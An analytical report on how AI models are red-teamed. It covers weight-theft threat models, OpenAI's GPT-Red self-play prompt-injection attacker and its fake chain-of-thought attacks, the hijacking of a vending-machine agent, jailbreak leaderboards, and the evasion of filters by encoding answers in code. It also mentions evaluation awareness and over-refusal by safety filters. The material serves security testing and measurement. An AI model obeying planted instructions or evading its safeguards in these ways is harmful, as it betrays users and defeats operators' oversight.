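In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) drew on interviews with more than 30 experts to identify 38 types of attack that could contribute to the theft of a model's weights. Only five are specific to AI, such as making a model run harmful code or copying its behaviour through a long series of queries. The rest are familiar from other kinds of espionage, including stolen passwords, unpatched software, compromised suppliers, bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

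Thieves can use these ordinary methods because weights are files that companies have to store, move between machines and load whenever the model answers a question. A thief may need only a less protected copy, however well the company guards the main one. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker mentioned that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. RAND therefore warns that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for neglecting another. A realistic simulation has to let the red team choose between the network, the staff and the building, as a thief can.

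RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer should be able to withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the testing becomes more demanding as the attackers become more capable:

| Level | Attackers to withstand | Testing RAND recommends |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Internal security reviews |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | External reviews, and programmes that invite outsiders to report flaws |
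| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Continuous penetration testing, and a well-funded elite outside team with access to designs and code |
| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Manual and automated attempts to get the weights out, with testers who have experience of intelligence agencies |
| **SL5** | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | A continuing search for vulnerabilities that nobody has yet reported |

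RAND offers these measures as benchmarks, not as a standard for compliance. In 2024 it judged that no developer could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. A simulated attack could not easily settle this, because a company cannot hire a red team that has a state's secret stock of software flaws.

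The experts also argued about whether to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The measure relies on the files being large, which RAND expected to make theft easier to notice or prevent. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption by considering an attacker who compresses the weights before smuggling them out of a data centre. If a limit made a theft take 100 days, an attacker who compressed the files to a tenth of their size would need only ten. A red team that tried to remove the uncompressed files might therefore overestimate the protection.

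RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind AI systems, some of which a person could reveal in a brief conversation. So a simulated theft of this knowledge would have to test people as well as computers. Public accounts of simulated thefts at AI companies are scarce, perhaps because a detailed account would help a real thief.

### The limits of simulation and the case for automation

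A full simulation takes skilled people a long time and covers only a few of the possible routes. RAND's 38 methods alone could form more than 50,000 different sequences of three. Most of those would make no sense, but no team could try all the rest.

The results are also hard to compare. Microsoft's 2026 update describes its findings in phrases such as "very high frequency", without giving the number of engagements or the share that succeeded. Even exact figures would not rank products fairly, since the team chooses a different attacker, goal and route for each. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, argue that attack success rates are of little use for comparing applications built for different purposes, because testers have to attack each one with questions that suit it, such as banking questions for a banking chatbot.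 Bullwinkel and colleagues leave comparisons to benchmarks, which put the same questions to every model, and use red teaming to look for harms that no benchmark yet covers. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed earlier exercises and research and concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

Srivastava and colleagues, who work for the technology company Infosys, see automation as the answer to the cost and slowness of manual red teaming. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) offers evidence for this view. Their company, Dreadnode, built an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses from more than 45 attack methods, carries out the attacks and scores the replies. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a language model that Meta released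 in 2025, without anyone having to write code. About 85 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

The speed is impressive, but the study does not establish its subtitle's claim that automation cuts the work from "weeks to hours". Dheekonda and colleagues did not time human experts on the same task, and they acknowledge that they have not formally compared the agent's choices with those of experts. The 674 attacks involved 7,727 trials, or more than 11 per attack on average, so a single attempt probably had a much lower chance of success than the reported 85 per cent. Another language model judged the replies, and Dheekonda and colleagues warn that such judges can share the faults of the models they assess.

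More importantly, every attack in the study was a jailbreak of a single model, with no surrounding product to break into and no defending team to avoid. The study is good evidence for automating adversarial testing, but it provides almost no evidence about adversarial simulation. Dreadnode's tool does include attacks on agents and their tools, which the company could test in a future study.

Microsoft's team has automated part of its work with PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates prompts, runs attacks and scores the results. Microsoft (2025) has since extended a product based on PyRIT from testing models to testing agents. But Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to choose the risks and design attacks on whole systems. They found that a language model can reliably recognise hate speech but is a less reliable judge in specialist fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

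The law firm ZwillGen points out in *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) that an agent under test may also help plan the attack on its own environment, much as ChatGPT agent helped CAISI. This could shorten the reconnaissance that many of Microsoft's most damaging attacks depended on, though people would still have to check the agent's answers against the real system.

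## Prompt injection tests of AI agents: GPT-Red and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Dreadnode automated attacks on a model with no product around it. Prompt injection is a natural next candidate for automation because it is a step in many attacks on whole products, and a machine can repeat and score it. In CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent, the injection was one step in a longer attack, but a tester can also study an injection alone. The tester gives an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising a web page, puts a hostile instruction at a fixed place in the page and checks whether the agent obeys it. This is an adversarial test of one rule, that an agent should not take orders from the material it reads, and it produces an attack success rate. The rate does not measure the rest of the attack, including how the hostile text would reach the agent and whether anyone would notice the result.

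OpenAI calls this kind of injection "indirect". It also uses "prompt injection" for direct attacks, in which a user types a message meant to override the instructions of the company that built the product, for example to extract a PIN that the model should keep secret. Direct injections are similar to jailbreaks. Models now resist direct injections much better than indirect ones, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was tested.

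### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed GPT-Red, a language model it had trained to find prompt injections and keeps for internal use. OpenAI had already described an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. GPT-Red used the same method on a much larger scale. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it spends on the reinforcement learning of its commercial models.

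GPT-Red learned by self-play, which means that an attacker and a group of defender models trained against each other. A typical round went as follows:

1. The training system chose a task, such as a web search, and one of the defenders to carry it out.
2. It chose where the attack would go, such as one search result, and gave GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
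3. GPT-Red drafted an attack, tried it on the defender, looked at what happened and revised it.
4. GPT-Red submitted a final version. If automatic checks found that it broke the rules, GPT-Red scored zero.
5. The defender resumed its task with the attack in place, and the system scored both models and adjusted them.

GPT-Red received a reward when a valid attack achieved the harmful goal. The defender received a reward for resisting the attack and also finishing the user's task. Without the second condition, the defender could learn to refuse everything or to ignore every document it opened.

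OpenAI adapted most of the settings from tasks it already used to train its models. The defenders browsed the web, read email and calendars, called functions supplied by developers, and edited code. In some settings GPT-Red had to hide its instructions in an image, such as a banner advertisement in a screenshot. The private data were simulated. GPT-Red could usually alter one search result, one email or a few unimportant files, but it could not change the user's instructions or how a tool worked.

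Wallace and colleagues call this a realistic attacker, but GPT-Red usually saw the user's latest message and sometimes a full record of what the defender did in response. Someone who plants text on a public website would rarely know either. The extra information improves training, but success rates obtained with it probably overstate how often such an attacker would succeed.

Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. As the defenders learned to resist these, it moved on to more elaborate deceptions. When OpenAI used only one defender in preliminary experiments, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI added defenders with different weaknesses. OpenAI also tested whether self-play was worthwhile in a smaller experiment. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved faster and became more resistant than those that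 trained against a fixed attacker.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For one test, it ranked a set of attacks by how often they worked, trained the new model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. OpenAI had already trained several previous models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

### What OpenAI measured

To test GPT-Red as an attacker, OpenAI reran a competition held in late 2025 by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In the original competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human attackers.

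Some of that advantage came from the chance to practise. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single untested attack, and considerably better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent with a message made to look like it came from a trusted administrator. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and to cancel another customer's order. This was the GPT-Red test closest to an adversarial simulation, although OpenAI mentions no defenders trying to catch the attack.

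GPT-5.6's failure rate as a defender varied widely with the attacks. The model failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. But MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, which had worked on GPT-5 more than 90 per cent of the time, still worked on GPT-5.6 up to 23 per cent of the time. In sets of attacks and scenarios that OpenAI kept out of training, the model resisted more than half the time in every set and 89 per cent of the time in the best.

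GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the competition's scenarios, while less than 4 per cent of its attempts on GPT-5.6 in those scenarios succeeded. GPT-5.6 is clearly the more resistant model, but nobody can work out how much more from these two figures, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is a share of attempts.

A model can also resist attacks because it has lost some of its normal abilities or has started to refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI says it checked GPT-5.6 for both problems and found neither.

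### A new attack with two discoverers

OpenAI claimed that GPT-Red had found a new class of attack, which it called a fake chain of thought. GPT-Red planted text that imitated a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes for itself before it answers, and the defending model treated the text as its own. One of GPT-Red's creators compared it to telling someone that one plus one is three and that they have already checked the sum. The attacks in OpenAI's test set succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and 4.1 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6.

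After MIT Technology Review published its article, researchers with no connection to OpenAI told the magazine that they had come up with a very similar attack at about the same time. Their attack, which they called chain-of-thought forgery, was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first described theirs in a blog post, and it updated its paper to credit the team's work. The reply does not settle who was first, because OpenAI compared when it privately found the attack with when the other team published theirs.

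The outside researchers also proposed an explanation for why the attack works. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it processed 313 harmful requests containing forged reasoning. The forged text was part of the user's message, but on average it registered as 79.1 per cent reasoning and 3.2 per cent user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model identifies the source of text by its style. If they are right, training a model to detect forged reasoning may leave it vulnerable to other imitations.

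### Whether the resistance extends to other attackers

Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from attacks by GPT-Red, which had also helped train the model under attack. But OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks written by people. It did substantially better than GPT-5.1 on TensorTrust, an outside benchmark of direct injections from an online game. OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition, and none worked on GPT-5.6 after a person corrected one grading error. These results are encouraging, but the attacks were written for older models, and their writers had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. CAISI's earlier tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that a model can resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to ones written for it.

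GPT-Red also has known gaps because it has had less training in attacks that unfold over a conversation or use images. A model trained against it has therefore had less exposure to these attacks, though human attackers can easily carry out the conversational ones. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told MIT Technology Review that the results looked "very promising" but that she expected human expertise to remain very important.

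Later figures from OpenAI suggest that indirect injection is still harder to defend against than direct injection. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. If both figures count single attempts, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones.

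There is little independent evidence. In November 2026 Gray Swan held a public contest in which 4,508 people attacked a range of models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeding. The contestants devised new attacks, unlike the GPT-5.6 test, which replayed earlier ones. But Gray Swan's summary does not separate prompt injections from jailbreaks, and GPT-6.1 Terra is a later model, so other measures may account for much of its resistance. The result is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its training generalises, but it can't show that GPT-Red was the cause.

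### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Developers' own reports are hard to compare. VentureBeat reviewed the safety documents of four companies in 2026 and found that Anthropic had tested injections in four kinds of use, OpenAI had tested them in one, and Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results from the same tests run on many companies' models. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It takes its attacks from its public competitions, which NIST considers a unique way to assess security against attackers who keep devising new methods.

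According to the news site iAfrica, which cites a TechCrunch report, attackers using prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time "within 15 attacks" and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. Anthropic's models did nearly as well as Google's. Since OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, Google must have reached its low rate without it.

The tracker's front page does not confirm the figure of 15. It defines the rates for chemical and biological misuse as the chance of a break within one attempt, but does not define the rate for prompt injection. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which draws on the same TechCrunch report, uses the phrase "across 15 different attacks". That could also mean an average over the 15, which would make 2.3 per cent the rate for a single attack. The iAfrica wording is probably right,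 because it is clearer and fits the UA.News description of the rate as a "probability of compromise".

A low score may also overstate a model's resistance to injection if the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report, thezvi called the model's resistance to injection "world class" but noted that it was much more aware of being evaluated than an earlier Gemini model. It is unclear how this awareness affects its behaviour.

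### Why a rate needs its attempt budget

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Solving for *p* from the 15-attempt rates gives about 0.16 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 17 per cent for Nemotron. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of attempts and adds Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg gives a rate of 64.7 per cent.

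| Attempts | Gemini 4 Argon | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.16% | 6.7% | 17% |
| **15 (reported)** | 2.3% | 64.7% | 94.3% |
| **100** | 14% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| **1,000** | 79% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The number of attempts allowed changes both the success rates and the comparison between models. Nemotron looks about 40 times as vulnerable as Argon at 15 attempts and more than 100 times as vulnerable at one. At 1,000 attempts, at least one attack would usually succeed against each model. Fakti.bg quotes the tracker's percentages without mentioning that they are based on 15 attempts, so its readers could easily take 2.3 per cent as the risk from a single hostile web page.

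These calculations do not predict real results, because real attempts are neither independent nor equally strong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks broke that model 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the formula would have given about 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100.

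The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If one attack in ten succeeded on half of a benchmark's scenarios and none ever succeeded on the rest, a single attempt would work 5 per cent of the time on average, but even 1,000 attempts per scenario could not break more than 50 per cent of them. An attacker who keeps failing is probably facing a hard scenario, so further attempts of the same kind will mostly fail too.

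In an experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker that saw the result of each attempt before making the next succeeded in more cases than one that made the same number of independent attempts. Attackers can also develop attacks on one model and try them on another. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's competitions, Zou said that between 15 and 50 per cent of attacks also worked on other models.

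The figure of 0.16 per cent could also be badly misleading if the attacks differ greatly in strength. If one of the 15 attacks on Argon worked 2.3 per cent of the time and the other 14 never did, the total would still be 2.3 per cent, but an attacker who knew which one to use would reach that rate on the first try.

Even a low success rate gives an attacker many successes over enough attempts. In a 2025 challenge run with UK AISI, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4 per cent, and The Decoder reported that every system failed at least one test. The November 2026 contest drew 5.7 million attempts. If each of the 26 models received an equal share, GPT-6.1 Terra's rate of 0.3 per cent would mean more than 600 successful attacks. That contest counted every user message as an attempt, so a ten-message conversation counted as ten attempts.

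The number of attempts a test should allow therefore depends on the attacker. An attacker who has to get a document past a careful employee may have one chance, while one who emails the same hidden instruction to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail has 10,000 chances. At an average success rate of 0.16 per cent, the email attack would succeed against about 16 people.

### Who funds the tracker

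Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls their conclusions. It also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises adversarial testing for leading AI developers, including an automated attacker trained on attacks from its competitions. The tracker draws on the same competitions, so a developer that has bought this testing might have an advantage, even though the tracker's exact items are private. Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* notes that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, sits on OpenAI's board.

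Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, but its own Nemotron had the worst reported score for prompt injection, so there is no sign that the partnership biased that result in its favour. But Gray Swan has another interest in poor scores. Its *Latest News* announces products that protect agents against indirect prompt injection, which customers are more likely to buy if they believe that models are unsafe without them. The day after the launch, Gray Swan added injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which Gray Swan had apparently protected.

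Rival benchmarks have the same problem. PromptArmor, another security vendor, claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to include successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. However, the reported figure for Carbon on Gray Swan's tracker is 2.5 per cent, which is low but means that some of Gray Swan's attacks also worked.

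## Universal jailbreak tests: measuring how hard safeguards are to break

A prompt injection can do damage if it works once, but someone who wants a model's help to build a weapon needs many answers. UK AISI therefore looked for universal jailbreaks when it tested ChatGPT agent. Testers have broken so many models that a developer learns little from knowing that a universal jailbreak exists. More recently, testers have tried to measure how much money or expert time it takes to find one.

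### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, one of the organisations that had tested ChatGPT agent, published a comparison of the main models from four companies. For this comparison, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example as a gap that the model has to fill in a fictional document. The rest support the attack by giving the model a persona, encoding the text or adding a follow-up message.

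The blocks combine into more than 100 million attacks, far too many to run. The team assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from blocks that tend to work in practice. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so none could adapt to a model's replies.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for technical information with little legitimate use, and half made the harmful purpose obvious. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 different requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75 per cent).

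| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks** | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| **Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks** | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average cost of finding one by random search** | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |

The totals count every attack that was universal in at least one domain, and they depend heavily on the mix of attacks. On Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. If FAR.AI had run 1,000 expert attacks and 500 random ones, Grok's total would probably have been about 800. The totals are useful for ranking these four models, but they aren't comparable with totals from another test.

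The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search. Timm and colleagues found that the two methods' success rates rose and fell together across Grok and Gemini in all five domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use an inexpensive random search to find out which domains need stronger safeguards, even though it would greatly underestimate how easily an expert could break them.

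*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) says the cost of breaking safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between models. That is true of Grok, while the gap between Gemini and the two strongest models is at least fiftyfold. The figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend.

The technical report does not support the announcement's claim that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain. The $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. None of the expert's attacks was universal in biology on Grok 4.5, whereas ten were on the previous version, Grok 4.3. Grok's developer had apparently strengthened its defences in biology, but its defences in the other four domains were about as weak as before or weaker. In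 cyber, a universal jailbreak cost only $24 to find.

### What a score of zero can prove

Suppose a share *p* of all attacks of a certain kind would work on a model. If a tester tries *n* of them, chosen at random, the chance that every one fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest value of *p* that is reasonably consistent with every attack failing. This limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*, or about 0.2 per cent for 1,500 attacks.

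However, this calculation requires a random sample, and one person chose 500 of FAR.AI's attacks. The 1,000 random attacks alone give a limit of about 0.3 per cent, or 300,000 of the 100 million possible attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could each have a great many universal jailbreaks made from the same blocks, and FAR.AI's search would still have had a fair chance of missing them all.

The limit does not apply to attacks that query a model repeatedly and improve with each reply. Timm and colleagues left these out because running them on this scale costs too much, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. They also gave the models no tools and sent each attack as one message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups.

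The scoring made a result of zero universal jailbreaks more likely. A smaller language model classified which attacks had succeeded, and five of FAR.AI's red-teamers checked its classifications on 600 responses. It rarely mistook a safe response for a harmful one, but it missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to reach the 75 per cent threshold. In biology it missed a third, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67 per cent and fall below the threshold.

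The errors cannot be spread that evenly, since ten attacks did pass in biology on Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors do not change the comparison between models, which is convincing for a gap as wide as 448 to zero. But the checkers had few successes to examine on Claude and GPT models, so it is hard to know how often the scoring model would miss a success on those models. A jailbreak that worked on half the requests in a domain would also leave a model's score at zero, although it might be very useful to an attacker.

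FAR.AI treats its test as a minimum standard, so a model that passes may still be insecure. A model that fails is vulnerable to known methods that other companies already defend against.

### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute instead measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert found and applied a publicly known weakness in the first system within 10 minutes, but breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new kind of attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

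These results are encouraging, but there are only two, and the institute does not name the systems. The time also depends on the expert's skill and luck, so another team might have needed three hours or 20. Defences have not improved this much everywhere. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a researcher at the institute, reported that breaking the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights, which let an attacker remove the safeguards, were about 15 times easier to break than closed models.

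More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a Gray Swan competition, capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that how strong safeguards are depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them. FAR.AI's results are consistent with this, since all four companies it tested make highly capable models.

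The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, while FAR.AI found none in two of the four it tested. These results are compatible because the institute's experts can spend hours studying one system and changing their approach, whereas FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks. The institute's method is probably the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, but FAR.AI's is easier to repeat on many models and its results depend less on who does the testing.

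### Constitutional Classifiers and layered filters

Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. They cite the safeguards OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT agent and the Constitutional Classifiers Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These classifiers are separate models that check what users ask and what the main model answers. To train them, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and uses a language model to turn it into thousands of examples. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can revise the list and retrain the classifiers.

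The filters make an attacker's job harder because a jailbreak has to get the model to help and also hide the request and the answer from the filters. For example, an attacker might ask for the answer in code, which can work if the main model understands the code and a smaller filter does not. The UK AI Security Institute warns that more capable models may be easier to attack this way if their filters do not improve too.

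In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a prototype protected by filters. Participants had to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four people succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filters therefore made the system harder to break but did not make it unbreakable.

Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's successor to Constitutional Classifiers, also uses the main model's internal activity to detect harmful content. An attacker can disguise the words of an answer, but the model still has to process the answer's meaning. Timm and colleagues consider such monitoring harder to bypass in many cases than a text-only filter, though developers have to calibrate it carefully. Attack methods are also improving. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the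 best-defended systems.

Filters also block some legitimate work. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic added a classifier that detects attempts to find or exploit software vulnerabilities and sends them to a different Claude model. According to the security company F5 (2026), Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped a known jailbreak technique in more than 99 per cent of tests but flagged some legitimate requests.

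A jailbreak test of a public product cannot reveal that some people have access to the model with its filters off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how about 50,000 people working for Anthropic's suppliers used its models without the blocking system. The setting that disabled the blocking also stopped the system from recording suspicious conversations for review. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job with one of these suppliers.

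### When attack success rates are comparable

FAR.AI used the same attacks, requests and cut-off for every model. Many published comparisons are much less careful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argued that attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They said a fair comparison requires rates that describe the same kind of success and a test that measures that success accurately.

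One of their examples comes from a study that compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2, an older model from Meta. The new method scored 0.89 and the established one 0.31. But the new method generated 392 answers to each harmful request, using 49 settings, and a request counted as a success if the best answer was harmful. The established method got only one answer per request. Even if each answer had a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 independent answers would be harmful about 98 per cent of the time. The comparison therefore cannot show which method is better.

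Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repeating a request would produce a harmful answer without any jailbreak. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each, using settings that made its answers highly varied. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88 per cent on the same model, and most of the others scored below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but anyone who claims a sophisticated method works should first show that it beats asking the same question repeatedly.

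A judge's errors can also make two equally harmful models look different. Suppose that each model gives harmful answers half the time and that the judge classifies 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. If the judge tends to miss harm in the first model's answers and to flag harmless answers from the second, it could report harmful-answer rates of 46 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the judge's errors separately for each model, which FAR.AI partly did.

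Even a fair comparison of models on one set of attacks may mislead readers about their resistance to others. *aiXamine* (2026) scores resistance out of 100. Against fixed jailbreaks, Grok 4.1 scored 99.1 and GPT-5 scored 98.8. Against PAIR, a method that adapts to the model's replies, GPT-5 scored 75 and Grok scored 38. Gemini 3's score fell from about 95 against the fixed jailbreaks to 20 against PAIR.

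This makes it hard to tell whether Grok has improved since FAR.AI's test. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank a later version, Grok 4.7, third, just above GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Grok's developer may have fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI found, or F5's attacks may not exploit them.

### Anthropic on refusals and single questions

Developers also have reason to worry about misleading scores, since they use scores to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends ways to design and report such tests. It points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that the model scored better on tests somebody built.

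Anthropic's first objection is to using refusal rates to measure safety. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, explains that a model refusing every question about suicide would score well but fail a person in crisis who needed sympathy and directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, a good answer often helps with the legitimate part of a request and leaves out the details that would make harm easier. Anthropic wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

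This criticism applies to FAR.AI's leaderboard, which scores models only on harmful requests. A model that refused to discuss chemistry at all would get a perfect score in that domain. FAR.AI's results therefore cannot show whether the safeguards that earned Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol their zeros also block legitimate requests. Other tests include harmless requests too. *Fortress*, from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, pairs each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that gives models credit for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

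Anthropic also objects to tests that consist of a single question. In one of its examples, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may seem harmless, but the whole conversation makes clear that the user is planning a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. If the tested model gives an inappropriate answer at any point, it fails the whole conversation.

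There is good evidence that single-question tests miss many weaknesses. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), people who attacked models over several messages succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against defences that had held automated single-message attacks to a success rate below 10 per cent. A more recent Cisco study of 15 closed models found that multi-message attacks had some success against every one.

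Anthropic's rule also makes results hard to compare, because longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. A model that gave a bad answer 2 per cent of the time, independently at each turn, would fail about 10 per cent of five-turn conversations and 18 per cent of ten-turn ones. Developers who adopt the rule need to report conversation length, just as they need to report the number of attempts in a prompt injection test.

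### Who decides what counts as a violation

Someone has to decide what a model should refuse before anyone can count violations. Companies disagree about this, partly because their products serve different purposes. For a leaderboard that is now retired, Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* used the company's own definitions of harm and focused on content that almost every developer would want to block. The company's later Fortress test drew on US and international law.

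Test writers can easily include requests that don't clearly break the rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests they had borrowed from the earlier study, which were supposed to break AI companies' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that, of ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in this category, but many of those successes may have been acceptable answers to requests that didn't break the policy.

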